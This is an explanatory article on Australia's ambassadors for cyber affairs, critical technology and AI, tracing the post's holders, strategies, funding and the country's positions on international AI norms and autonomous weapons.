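# Australia's cyber and critical technology ambassadors and their AI diplomacy

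## The post and the people who have held it

Australia has had an ambassador for cyberspace since January 2017. The ambassador works at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) in Canberra and leads the country's diplomacy on subjects such as state-backed hacking, cybercrime and the rules that governments should follow online. The government has since expanded the job to include critical technology, meaning technology that could significantly enhance Australia's national interests or put them at risk. In October 2026, it also added artificial intelligence (AI) to the title.

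Four people have held the post: Tobias Feakin, Brendan Dowling, Jessica Hunter and Derek Bopping. The government designed the post for cyber security, which partly determined what the ambassadors could do about AI.

### An ambassador for a subject

A thematic ambassador covers a subject instead of a country. Most ambassadors live in a foreign capital and deal mainly with one government, but a thematic ambassador is based in their home country and travels to wherever other governments are discussing the subject.

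Australia has several ambassadors for particular issues. On the day the foreign minister, Penny Wong, named Dowling to the cyber post, she also named Richard Feakes ambassador for counter-terrorism. That ambassador leads international counter-terrorism work and deals closely with domestic agencies, according to *Ambassadors for Counter-Terrorism and Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (Wong, 2023). Feakes also joined two standing bodies, a federal counter-terrorism board and a joint committee with New Zealand. Lynn Bell became ambassador to counter modern slavery, people smuggling and human trafficking in June 2023. The Australian Government says the duties of her post include representing the country at selected meetings and co-chairing, at senior official level, the Bali Process, the main regional forum on trafficking.

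The cyber ambassador's rank makes it easier to get meetings abroad, but in Australia the ambassador is one of many senior officials and has to work through other departments.

### Why the government created the post

The idea for the post came from *Australia's Cyber Security Strategy* (2016), which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published after leading a classified review of cyber security. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull launched the strategy on 21 April 2016 with more than A$230 million in funding over four years. He promised three new positions: a minister to assist him on cyber security, a special adviser in his department, and a "Cyber Ambassador" whom the foreign minister would appoint.

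Australia was already active in cyber diplomacy. It had chaired the United Nations expert group that concluded in 2012–13 that existing international law applies in cyberspace. In 2013 it joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, and in 2014–15 it opened formal cyber talks with China, India, Japan and South Korea. Several agencies shared the work. For example, the federal police trained Pacific police, and the Attorney-General's Department helped Pacific governments reform their criminal justice systems. The ambassador's job was to give this work "a coordinated, consistent and influential voice" and to look for practical ways to cooperate with other countries.

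The government had two further motives. Most of the cybercrime aimed at Australians came from overseas, so better policing at home could have only a limited effect. The government also wanted someone to argue against state censorship of the internet and in favour of norms, which are agreed but not legally binding expectations of how states behave. One norm it was promoting in 2016 was that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

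Feakin, the first ambassador, helped shape the plan as a member of the independent expert panel that supported the review. In *The new Australian Cyber Security Strategy*, published on the day of the launch while he was still at a think tank, Feakin (2016) welcomed the government's new commitment and warned that the hard work of implementation was only beginning. Less than seven months later, he was responsible for part of that work.

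The Australian Foreign Minister's release *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs* (2016) lists his duties as leading Australia's international cyber effort, supporting cyber capacity building in the region, and advocating for an internet open to everyone. Capacity building here means helping other countries acquire the skills, laws and systems to protect themselves. The release does not mention AI.

Few countries had such a post at the time. Australia announced Feakin's appointment in November 2016, although the technology news site iTnews, in its report on Hunter's appointment, says Denmark pioneered the role in 2017 and Australia followed soon after. DFAT's *International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021) describes an annual closed-door retreat that the Australian and Danish ambassadors co-chair. The first, in San Francisco and Silicon Valley in 2019, brought together senior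 officials from 21 countries, technology executives and academics. The second took place online because of the pandemic.

### What the ambassador can do

Much of the work is negotiation and persuasion. DFAT's *Multilateral engagement* presents Australia as an "honest broker" in UN discussions of cyber security, which now continue in the Global Mechanism, under the UN committee for disarmament and international security. The discussions concern norms for how states should behave, such as protecting critical infrastructure and responding when another state asks for help. Because the norms are voluntary, diplomats rely on persuading other governments and criticising those that ignore what they have agreed.

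DFAT's *Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology*, which predates the change of title in October 2026, names the department as the lead on international cyber and technology matters across the whole government and the ambassador as coordinator of that work. One small section of DFAT supported Feakin when he started, but by 2021 the department had a full branch for cyber affairs and critical technology.

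The post's funded work is in regional aid. A cooperation programme that ran from 2016 to 2024 paid for training and other projects in the Indo-Pacific. When Feakin left, he put the government's investment at A$100 million and the number of projects at more than 100, according to iTnews' *Australia's first cyber ambassador moves on*. The programme's successor, the Southeast Asia and Pacific Cyber Program, has A$43.2 million until 2028. DFAT lists A$26.2 million for emergency response teams, A$16.7 million for replacing or securing vulnerable technology in the Pacific and A$4.5 million for incident response in Southeast Asia. These sums add up to A$47.4 million, and DFAT does not explain why this exceeds the stated total. The budgets come from government strategies, so the ambassador helps to deliver the programmes but does not decide their size.

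The emergency teams brought the post closer to operations. DFAT leads them, and other agencies and private companies supply specialists. The teams go to a Pacific country only when its government asks. Dowling discussed their make-up and readiness on the researcher Miah Hammond-Errey's podcast, Technology and Security, in an interview about the outlook for 2024.

### What the ambassador cannot do

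The 2016 strategy left overall responsibility for cyber security policy with the Prime Minister's department, so from the beginning the ambassador represented abroad a policy that others led. Feakin was to work under the guidance of the foreign minister, then Julie Bishop, and DFAT's senior diplomats, according to iTnews' *Meet Australia's first 'cyber ambassador'*. He was also to work with Dan Tehan, the minister assisting the Prime Minister on cyber security.

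A holder of the post can still influence that policy. The Australian Foreign Minister's release *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2023) gave Dowling "a key role" in developing the national cyber security strategy for 2023–2030, though he would be contributing to a document that the whole government would be responsible for.

The ambassador cannot regulate AI. Foreign ministers have given the post diplomatic duties, such as leading engagement with other countries, building their capacity and helping them respond to incidents. These duties do not include making rules for companies or deciding which AI systems Australians may use. An ambassador can argue for an international norm on AI, but it would be up to ministers and parliament to turn it into Australian law.

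The government has also been cautious about regulation as a diplomatic aim. In the international strategy it launched in April 2021, it said its work on international peace and stability would concentrate on the use or misuse of critical technologies "rather than regulating the technologies themselves". This statement is about peace and stability between states and leaves open what Australia might do in its domestic law, so iTnews' *Australia adds critical tech focus in new regional cyber strategy* went a little far in taking it to mean that the government had ruled regulation out.

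### The cross-government group

The 2021 strategy gave the ambassador a formal means of coordinating. The holder would chair an International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Group, meeting every quarter, to find and use opportunities to promote Australia's interests abroad. DFAT's *Australia's International Cyber and Critical Tech Engagement Strategy* (2021) names nine members:

- DFAT itself
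- the Attorney-General's Department
- the Australian Federal Police
- the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence and cyber security agency
- the Department of Defence
- the Department of Home Affairs, which is responsible for domestic security
- the industry and science department
- the infrastructure and communications department
- the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, through its office for critical technology policy

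The list shows that many parts of government had a stake in technology diplomacy before the ambassador's title included AI. A chair can call these bodies together and press them to agree on a position before an international meeting. But DFAT's description does not give the ambassador authority to overrule, for example, Defence on military technology or the industry department on business policy.

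It is unclear whether the group still meets. DFAT's web page on cyber affairs, which postdates the launch of the national strategy in November 2023, still describes the ambassador as coordinating across government but does not mention the group. This is weak evidence that the group has lapsed, since a short public page need not list internal committees. Its membership must have changed at least in form, because the government has reorganised some of the departments since 2021.

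### The holders

Foreign ministers have usually announced new ambassadors without saying when they would start, so the table lists announcement and handover dates separately.

| Holder | Announced | Started | Left | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobias Feakin | 10 November 2016 | January 2017 | End of 2022 | Australian Strategic Policy Institute |
| Brendan Dowling | 25 May 2023 | Unknown | Mid-August 2025 | Department of Home Affairs |
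| Hugh Watson (acting) | – | August 2025 | Unknown; still acting until Hunter's appointment in October 2025 | DFAT |
| Jessica Hunter | 19 October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown; successor announced October 2026 | ASD |
| Derek Bopping | 24 October 2026 | Unknown | In post | ASD |

**Tobias Feakin** was a researcher who had directed national security programs at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, since 2012 and had founded its International Cyber Policy Centre. Before that, he studied security at the University of Bradford, where he earned a doctorate, and held research and advisory positions with bodies including the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

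Feakin probably left the post at the end of 2022, the date he gave in a LinkedIn statement that iTnews reported. FST Media, a trade publication, also gives his term as 2017 to 2022. Some biographies have him in the post until 2023, possibly because almost five months passed before Wong named a successor. In her release, Wong thanked Feakin for his work since January 2017 but did not name anyone who had acted in the meantime.

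**Brendan Dowling** came from inside the government, where he had run the Cyber and Critical Technology Coordination Centre at Home Affairs and earlier held a senior position at the Australian embassy in the United States. James Riley's *Meet our new Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* called him an "under-the-radar public servant", a description that did not fit Feakin. Dowling returned to Home Affairs in mid-August 2025 as deputy secretary for critical infrastructure and protective security, according to iTnews' *Australia's new cyber affairs ambassador sourced from ASD*.

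Hugh Watson was then acting ambassador for about two months before Wong announced a permanent replacement. Watson came from the staff who already supported the post. Information Age's *Australia appoints new cyber affairs ambassador* reported that he was an assistant secretary in DFAT's cyber affairs and critical technology branch.

**Jessica Hunter** had spent about 20 years in cyber security, most of them at ASD and its Australian Cyber Security Centre. According to ASPI's speaker biography, *Jessica Hunter*, she led the national response to cyber incidents, headed two of the centre's divisions, and advised the department that runs Parliament's services for a time in 2021. The Australian Foreign Minister's release *Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology* (2025) also mentions a secondment to the US National Security Agency and a job leading technical teams on cyber threats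 at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

**Derek Bopping** also came from ASD. The government announced him on 24 October 2026, about a year after Hunter, and the Australian Government Directory lists him as an ambassador in Canberra. He is the first person to take the post with AI in its title.

Terms have become shorter, from six years for Feakin to a little over two for Dowling and roughly one for Hunter. The post has also passed from a think-tank researcher who had written publicly about cyber policy to a Home Affairs official and then to two people from an intelligence agency. The later ambassadors brought operational experience, and Hunter at least had worked inside the British and American agencies that Australia relies on most. But such officials rarely publish their own opinions, so it is harder to know what they thought about subjects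 such as AI before they began to speak for the government.

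## How AI became part of the job

The duties that the government announced for the ambassador in 2016 concerned cyberspace and did not mention AI. By 2021, the government had added critical technology to the job and named AI as an example. Wong singled AI out when she appointed Hunter in 2025, and a year later AI became part of the ambassador's title.

### From a cyber strategy to a wider one

In October 2017, nine months after Feakin started, Julie Bishop launched Australia's first International Cyber Engagement Strategy. A DFAT overview of the government's cyber bodies lists the strategy's seven themes: digital trade, cyber security, cybercrime, international security, internet governance and cooperation, human rights and democracy online, and technology for development. AI was not a separate theme.

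The themes were broad, however, and some covered problems that AI would later make worse. Bishop's examples of cyber affairs in foreign policy included intellectual property theft and operations to influence elections, as Jenkins reported in *Submissions open for DFAT’s next strategy on international cyber and technology policy* (2020). According to Feakin and Weaver in *Cyber diplomacy*, the strategy also included information on how Australia authorises and conducts offensive cyber operations in support of its armed forces.

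In April 2020, DFAT asked the public for submissions on a successor that would add critical technology, citing the "increasing interdependencies and linkages" between Australia's interests in cyber and technology policy. Submissions had to answer at least one of six questions. None named AI, but one was about which technological developments posed the greatest risks and opportunities for Australia and the Indo-Pacific, and another was about which values and principles Australia should promote. Feakin later wrote that the consultation had included meetings with more than 100 experts from over 70 organisations.

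### When the title changed

It is unclear exactly when Australia added "and Critical Technology" to the title. The online *List of Australian envoys* gives January 2020 but cites no official document from that time. It is also unreliable about this post, since it leaves out Dowling and counts Feakin's term from the day his appointment was announced.

There is some evidence for a later date. Jenkins still called Feakin the "ambassador for cyber affairs" on 23 April 2020. The new title was in use by 21 April 2021, when Marise Payne, then foreign minister, launched the wider strategy. She noted in her speech, *Launch of the International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy* (2021), that Feakin's office had changed its name. The change therefore probably came between those dates, although Jenkins may have used an old title.

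The government expanded Feakin's mandate to reflect the central role of technology in geopolitics, according to the episode notes for the National Security Podcast's *Australia’s Ambassador for Cyber Affairs and Critical Technology on a values-based approach*. Feakin similarly wrote in his introduction to the 2021 strategy that competition over technology was "increasingly at the centre of international politics".

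### AI in the 2021 strategy

The government defined critical technologies by their possible effects on Australia's national interests, which include prosperity, social cohesion and national security. In the strategy, DFAT gives six examples:

- cyberspace
- AI
- 5G mobile networks
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects connected to the internet
- quantum computing
- synthetic biology

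The list is explicitly incomplete, so the government could add a technology to the ambassador's work without rewriting the definition. Cyberspace is on the list, so the new category covered all of the ambassador's earlier work. AI had no special status, and none of the strategy's 15 chapters is specifically about it.

DFAT grouped the chapters under three "pillars":

| Pillar | Aim | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
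| Values | Technology that upholds liberal democratic values | Democratic principles; human rights; ethics; diversity and gender equality |
| Security | International peace and stability, and secure and resilient technology | Peace and stability; disinformation; cyber security; cybercrime; online harms |
| Prosperity | Sustainable economic growth and development | Regional connectivity; markets and supply chains; research and industry; technical standards; internet governance; digital trade |

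In the human rights chapter, DFAT said that well-designed AI systems could reduce discrimination by removing unconscious bias from decisions, and could improve medical diagnosis. It also warned that developers could build bias into algorithms and data, and that governments were using facial recognition to monitor people's everyday lives in ways that broke human rights law.

Payne and Feakin each signed an opening statement, and only Payne's mentions AI. She expected AI to add trillions of dollars to the global economy and to help doctors diagnose disease earlier. Feakin wrote about technology in general and the advantages for countries that manage it well. He led the work on the strategy during 2020, so he clearly had some influence on its AI passages. But they state government policy and are not evidence of his personal views.

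### Ethics

The most direct instructions for diplomacy on AI are in the ethics chapter, which commits Australia to three actions:

- **Action 9:** take part in multilateral forums to shape global ethical principles and frameworks for critical technologies.
- **Action 10:** share good practice in designing, developing and using these technologies ethically.
- **Action 11:** work with industry, civil society and researchers on non-binding ethical frameworks.

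All three actions apply to critical technologies in general, but much of the chapter is about AI. For example, it raises the question of how autonomous systems reach their decisions and describes Australia's role as a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI. DFAT wanted any ethical framework to rest on existing international law, including human rights law. It said Australia would oppose new principles inconsistent with that law, because they could confuse states about their existing obligations.

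Australia already had a set of AI principles that it could promote. The industry department had released its AI Ethics Framework in November 2019 to guide businesses and governments that develop or use AI in Australia. It has eight principles:

1. the wellbeing of people, society and the environment
2. respect for human values
3. fairness
4. protection of privacy, and security
5. reliability and safety
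6. transparency, including explanations of what a system does
7. contestability, meaning that people can challenge what an AI system does to them
8. accountability

The principles are voluntary, and the government called them "aspirational". DFAT cited the framework as an example of the practices it would share with other countries. This gave the ambassador a specific framework to present abroad, although another department had written it for use in Australia.

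Payne went further in her launch speech, listing wellbeing, fairness, privacy protection and security, transparency, and accountability among the principles Australia would promote internationally. These closely match five of the eight AI principles, in the same order, but Payne applied them to critical technologies as a whole and to the internet. She left out reliability and safety, which have since become much more prominent in Australian AI policy.

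In the speech, her main concern about AI was surveillance. She said AI-powered surveillance could help the police if it had the right design and safeguards, but that some governments had used such systems to target political dissidents. She asked technology companies to ensure authoritarianism was not "baked in" to their products, and to reconsider doing business with those who used technology to oppress people.

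### Money and projects

The expansion into critical technology came with new funding, but only a little of it was clearly for AI. At the launch, Payne announced a further A$20.5 million for DFAT's regional cooperation programme, to strengthen cyber and technology resilience in the Mekong region and develop technical standards across Southeast Asia. She promised another A$17 million to help Pacific countries with cyber security, online safety and disinformation. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute was to receive A$1.5 million for the Sydney Dialogue, a new summit on cyber and critical technology.

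One of the projects was specifically about AI. The University of Technology Sydney would help governments in Southeast Asia learn to use AI ethically in public services. Payne did not say how much it would cost or how many officials it would train. A second project, with Standards Australia, would help countries in the region adopt international standards for critical and emerging technologies. The project could have included AI, but Payne did not say so.

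The government was also spending A$12.7 million over four years on research with India. The programme drew more than 50 applications in its first round, and Payne announced three grants for work on the ethics of quantum technology, ethics in the supply chains of global technology companies, and privacy and security in new telecommunications networks.

The partnership with India did later fund work on AI, through DFAT. In a report it funded, eight researchers recommended in September 2025 that Australia do more to help Indo-Pacific countries assess the effects of AI, according to the Social Cyber Institute's *Australia can gain from stronger diplomacy on AI* (2025). Glenn Withers, an economist at the Australian National University, argued that no country could assess all the uses of AI by itself. The recommendation was outside advice to the government, so it does not show that the ambassador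 had taken up the idea.

DFAT also said in 2021 that it would add critical technology to the cyber affairs course it had taught diplomats at its Diplomatic Academy since 2017. The training matters because a small team in Canberra cannot attend every meeting where AI comes up.

### The 2023 strategy

On 22 November 2023, the government launched its Cyber Security Strategy for 2023–2030, which in practice replaced the 2021 strategy as the main guide to the ambassador's work. The DFAT page on multilateral engagement describes the new strategy as the statement of Australia's values and interests in cyber diplomacy, and the Foreign Minister's 2025 release says that Hunter would steer international engagement under it. Neither mentions the 2021 strategy, so the formal status of that earlier strategy is unclear.

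The 2021 strategy was about foreign policy and covered a range of technologies, while the 2023 strategy is about cyber security, mostly within Australia. Of its six "shields", or areas of work, only the last, "resilient region and global leadership", is mainly international. A DFAT summary lists helping neighbouring countries with cyber security, upholding international law and norms, imposing costs on malicious actors, and keeping the internet open. It also says that Australia will advocate for technologies that are "safe and secure by design". That could include AI, as could the shield called "safe technology", but the summary mentions neither AI nor the ethics principles.

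The new regional programme, the Southeast Asia and Pacific Cyber Program, also has a narrower name than its predecessor, the Cyber and Critical Technology Cooperation Program. This does not prove that DFAT stopped working on AI, since the ambassador kept critical technology in the title and DFAT still says it wants countries to design and use critical technologies in line with international law. But judging by what DFAT published, AI was less prominent in the ambassador's instructions after 2023 than before, just as governments and companies were paying far more attention to it.

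### The appointment releases

The announcements of new ambassadors show AI's return to prominence. Foreign Minister Wong's May 2023 release announcing Dowling's appointment does not mention AI. She described the ambassador's duties as leading international engagement on cyber and critical technology while delivering "cyber capacity building, crisis response and resilience". She called cyber affairs an integral part of foreign and strategic policy, and the only specific task she gave him was to help develop the new cyber security strategy.

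In October 2025, Wong's release on Hunter referred to "the rapidly evolving domain of artificial intelligence" and counted it among Australia's foreign policy priorities. Much of the surrounding text was not new. The first two sentences of its second paragraph, on how technology affects international relations, are almost identical to a passage in the 2021 strategy. The next sentence adds AI to a sentence from DFAT's cyber affairs web page that calls cyber and critical technology "foreign policy priorities".

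The change was therefore deliberate but small. Wong gave Hunter no separate duties on AI. As with Dowling, the practical work Wong described was building cyber capacity and responding to incidents in the region, and Hunter was to follow the cyber security strategy.

Bopping's title, announced on 24 October 2026, went further by naming AI. The ambassador could already work on AI because the 2021 definition of critical technology included it. The new title raised AI's standing by placing it on a par with cyber affairs, and let other governments see whom to approach about it.

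### Australian AI policy in late 2026

In November 2026, shortly after the new title was introduced, the government announced mandatory safeguards for AI developers, a major change in domestic policy from 2021, when DFAT was promoting voluntary principles. Companies will have to report breaches and allow independent safety evaluations of their models, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026). The government plans to set up the regulator and legislate the safeguards in 2027, and also to update criminal law, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026).

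The plan followed a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that involved OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Neither Information Age nor Xinhua connects the ambassador's new title with the breach or the regulator. The government changed the title before it announced the safeguards, so the announcement cannot have prompted the change, though officials may have been working on both at the same time.

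Wong explained the foreign policy side in a speech to the Senate on 24 November. The day before, Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026) reported that she would name AI alongside forces such as competition between the United States and China and the growing influence of middle powers. In the speech, she listed emerging technologies as one of six fundamental shifts in the world. She said that AI was making foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise" and was changing how countries fight wars.

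Wong wanted Australia to work with other countries so that the race to build the most advanced AI, known as frontier AI, would not reward "speed over prudence". She mentioned building trust between countries, cooperating when things go wrong, and making the world's response match the power of the technology. The first two resemble the ambassador's existing work on cyber security, where governments use confidence-building measures to avoid misunderstandings and help each other after attacks. She also said that Australia welcomed investment in frontier AI on "terms that work for all Australians".

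She argued that Australia had helped shape the international order on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety, and intended to do so again with AI. She did not cite cyber norms, the ambassador's own field, as a precedent. Neither Xinhua nor Information Age reported that she mentioned the ambassador, so the speech shows that AI had become a priority for the foreign minister but not how much of the work Bopping would do.

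Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, agreed with Wong that AI was a security issue but doubted that Australia had the skills to match its ambitions. "You can't shape a technology you can't operate," he told Information Age, the society's publication. He pointed to a fault at Microsoft that had disrupted the federal police and the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, and to large companies that were moving technology jobs overseas. His society represents technology workers, so it has an interest in keeping those jobs in Australia. Still, an ambassador who proposes rules for frontier AI will have more influence if Australia has experts who can test the systems, and the planned regulator could help with that.

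Bopping's resources for AI are also unclear. When the government expanded the post to cover critical technology, it followed up with a strategy, new money and at least one AI project. There is no sign yet of a similar package for the 2026 title, or of extra staff or new duties. The regional programme described on DFAT's website has funding until 2028, but the items listed are all for cyber security.

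## What the ambassadors have said about rules for AI and its military use

Australia's approach to international rules for AI grew out of its approach to hacking. The 2021 strategy argued that the rules governments had accepted for cyberspace could also guide their use of other critical technologies, and Dowling later applied similar reasoning to AI. The ambassador has a smaller role on weapons that use AI, because Australia has a separate ambassador for arms control.

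### The argument of the 2021 strategy

The strategy builds on existing law. All UN members had already agreed that international law, including the whole UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. DFAT argued that the same law "applies to the design, development and use of critical technologies by states". By that argument, the bans on the use of force and on coercive interference in another country's elections would still apply if a government used an AI system to do either.

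On peace and stability, DFAT preferred to focus on how states use technology instead of regulating the technology itself. It worried that misuse could lead governments to misread each other and cause unintended conflict. It also thought critical technologies could help armed forces and police decide when to use force and better comply with the law. Banning a whole technology would give up those benefits, although DFAT did not state this reasoning.

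As a model for new rules, DFAT suggested the UN cyber framework, which has four parts:

- existing international law
- 11 voluntary norms, which all states agreed in 2015 would guide them
- confidence-building measures, such as talks about states' rights and duties when they use offensive cyber capabilities
- capacity building, so that every country is able to follow the norms

DFAT tentatively suggested that the framework "could provide a model" for particular technologies. It said states might clarify how the law applies to a given technology, or consider whether extra voluntary norms would be worthwhile. It did not draft any norms for AI. Payne, then Australian Foreign Minister, was bolder at the launch, where she quoted President Joe Biden's call to "shape the rules" for new technology and for behaviour in areas including AI.

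The framework's record in cyberspace is mixed. DFAT complained that some states "increasingly flout international law and norms". Between December 2017 and April 2021, Australia publicly blamed foreign states for malicious cyber activity nine times, six of them involving Russia. The norms gave Australia a standard to cite but did not stop the attacks, and voluntary norms for AI would probably have the same weakness. DFAT also promised to work out how to deter irresponsible uses of critical technology, but did not say what this would involve for AI.

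### An AI attack on a hospital

Suppose an autonomous AI system breaks into a hospital network in another country and encrypts the patient records, so doctors have to cancel operations. The framework's expectations of the attacker's government depend on who ran the system.

If a government agency ran a cyber operation, the government is responsible for it under international law. Under one of the norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides to the public. According to the legal position DFAT attached to the strategy, whether a cyber operation counts as a use of force depends on its scale and effects, including any deaths and injuries the attacker could reasonably expect.

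If the damage matched that of a conventional armed attack, the victim could use force in self-defence. The force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the victim would have to report it to the UN Security Council. In less serious cases, the victim could take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to make the attacker stop or provide compensation. During a war, the attacker could also lawfully target only military objectives.

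If criminals ran the system, their government is not automatically responsible. But under the norms, it should respond to appropriate requests for help, act against attacks from its territory on critical infrastructure, and cooperate in prosecuting the criminals. The victim's government should also protect its infrastructure beforehand and consider the wider context before blaming anyone.

So far, the attacker's use of AI makes little difference, which is the main advantage of rules about conduct. The framework gives less guidance when the system does something its operators did not choose. Suppose a government agency uses it to attack a military supplier, and it goes on to attack the hospital through a shared network. The agency's conduct would probably still be attributed to the state, but the norm concerns activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure. DFAT does not say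 whether it is enough that the agency knowingly released a system it could not fully predict. A state is also responsible for private groups that act under its "direction or control", but this test is hard to apply if the state only supplied the AI system and the system selected the targets.

The norms place no duties on the company that developed the AI model. Under them, states should prevent the spread of malicious tools, but a general-purpose model that can write both ordinary software and malware does not clearly count as one.

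The speed of cyber attacks is another problem. In 2017, George Brandis, then attorney-general, argued that a state could defend itself before a devastating cyber attack that might come "in a split-second". DFAT repeated the argument in its legal position, but did not say how much human judgement a state must keep if it relies on AI to respond that quickly.

Australia can also impose sanctions on the people responsible for a cyberattack. The attack must be significant, and Dowling told Technology and Security in early 2024 that one on a hospital would be "clearly significant". But ministers first need convincing evidence of who did it. By Dowling's account, Australia took about 18 months after the theft of data from the health insurer Medibank to impose sanctions on a Russian citizen, Alexander Ermakov. If an AI system carried out most of an attack, investigators might find even fewer traces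 of the people behind it.

### The ambassadors' own statements

In May 2020, Feakin addressed an informal meeting of Security Council members on cyber stability and conflict prevention. He said Australia would "act in accordance with the recommendations" of the UN's expert group on cyberspace and called on all countries to do the same. The passage DFAT quotes in the 2021 strategy is about cyber norms and does not mention AI.

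In his introduction to the strategy, Feakin wrote that he expected some trends to need further responses, but that the foundations of Australia's diplomacy would "remain the same". He also discussed the strategy on the National Security Podcast in May 2021, but Policy Forum's (2021) announcement of the episode does not single out AI.

Dowling was more direct in his 2024 interview, calling the rush to bring AI to market "problematic". He said that companies were releasing models "without some guardrails" and that people could easily repurpose open-source models. He described the spread of AI-generated child abuse material as "already unprecedented".

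Dowling's remedy was close to that of the 2021 strategy. He said governments should "apply the same principles" they had applied to earlier problems, and he rejected the idea that technology moves too fast for them to regulate. Guardrails on AI models would regulate the technology itself, which the strategy had said was not Australia's aim in its work on peace and stability. Dowling did not contradict the strategy, because he was talking mainly about safety and crime. But his example shows that AI is hard to separate from its uses, since a company's decisions before it releases a model affect how easily others can misuse it.

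Dowling expected AI to make malware and disinformation easier to produce on a large scale. When Hammond-Errey asked how countries could work together against AI-enabled disinformation, Dowling talked mostly about platforms such as TikTok and Facebook. He wanted them to develop their own safeguards, because he did not think governments should always intervene. On cyber threats in general, he thought a joint message from 20 Indo-Pacific countries would have more effect than Australia "standing on a mountain and yelling".

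He also worried about who would benefit from AI. If a few places held most of the computing power, many countries in the region would have little access to it, and companies would build tools that did not suit people whose data they lacked. He compared this with the market for 5G equipment, where governments had let very few suppliers become dominant. He said Australia did not want to depend entirely on Silicon Valley and should look for specialised contributions it could make. He did not discuss military AI.

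Fewer statements by Hunter are on record. In July 2026, when Hunter was probably still ambassador, DFAT officials delivered at least two of Australia's statements at the first full session of the Global Mechanism, the UN forum on cyber security. On 21 July, in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Australian Statement on Norms, Rules and Standards* (2026), Nithya Evers called the norms a "fundamental pillar" of responsible behaviour. The next day, in the Mission's *Australian Statement on International Law* (2026), Lara Sveinsson repeated that existing law applies in cyberspace.

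Another statement that month, from the Australian Mission to the United Nations, warned that AI was making it easier to "generate and spread propaganda", plan physical attacks and select targets. It said that states' responses must follow the agreed norms and international law, including the laws of war. Five years after the strategy, Australia was still applying the cyber framework to new threats. Hunter may have delivered the statement herself or had an official do it.

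We found no speech or interview in which Hunter or Bopping set out their own views of AI rules. Bopping's appointment was only six weeks old in early December 2026. We also found no remarks on AI by any of the four ambassadors at parliamentary hearings. Such speeches, interviews or remarks may well exist.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, although governments have long disagreed about the exact definition. Since 2014, they have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts excessively cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

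In Australia, the military use of AI falls more naturally to the ambassador for arms control and counter-proliferation. Wong named Rachel Moseley to that post on the same day she named Bopping to his. Moseley's duties include supporting the effective regulation of conventional arms, according to Xinhua's *Australia appoints new ambassador for arms control, counter-proliferation* (2026). She was already running DFAT's arms control branch and succeeds Vanessa Wood, who had held the post since 2023. Bopping's title now includes AI, so the two ambassadors will have to coordinate on its military uses.

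Australia has consistently supported the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. In the 2021 strategy, DFAT welcomed the group's conclusion that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons. According to a United Nations record, an Australian delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2023 that the issues were complex but the group had made important progress, and Australia wanted it to continue.

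On 12 May 2025, Sean Minehan, a second secretary at Australia's UN mission, read a joint statement for 21 countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The statement called the group's work on the elements of a possible agreement "promising" (Australian Mission to the United Nations, 2025). In a November 2025 paper for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Australian government (2025) said the treaty was "equipped to address new weapons technologies".

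The Australian campaign group SafeGround wanted faster action, and its *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) said the expert group had "proven unable to reach a meaningful outcome". That was a fair judgement in April 2025, when the paper was published, but the expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, confirms that existing law applies, and calls for human judgement and control. It also includes measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

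The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. At that meeting, several countries regretted that the group's compromise had dropped requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, and that investigators be able to trace the weapons' decisions. Australia did not speak in this discussion, although members could also make general statements the day before.

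### Voluntary declarations and other UN debates

Governments have also worked on military AI outside the CCW. REAIM, a series of meetings on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, produced texts in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and the United States has led a separate Political Declaration. These texts are voluntary, like the cyber norms, which makes them similar to the approach DFAT preferred in 2021. That similarity does not show who represented Australia or which texts it endorsed, though the endorsements can be checked in the lists of endorsing governments.

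Wong spoke for Australia at the Security Council in late September 2025, according to an article on military AI that Transcend (2026) republished. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported from Geneva that 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. The total alone does not show how Australia voted.

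### A treaty or existing law

Supporters of a binding treaty agree with Australia that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they think it is too general. At the September 2026 meeting, Austria warned that without a treaty, governments would interpret the law in many different ways. New Zealand said a treaty would create common obligations and help states comply with the laws of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It complained that the expert group's report restated general rules but gave developers and soldiers no guidance on how to follow them.

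Consortium News' *Red Lines & AI Warfare* (2026) made a similar case to Australian readers, arguing that removing people from decisions about whom to attack, and when, would increase the harm to civilians because the weapons would act faster, on a larger scale and with built-in biases. The article that Transcend republished said that Australia seemed "unwilling to place any limits" on such weapons. This is too strong, since Australia accepts that the laws of war limit every weapon, although relying on existing law adds no new limits.

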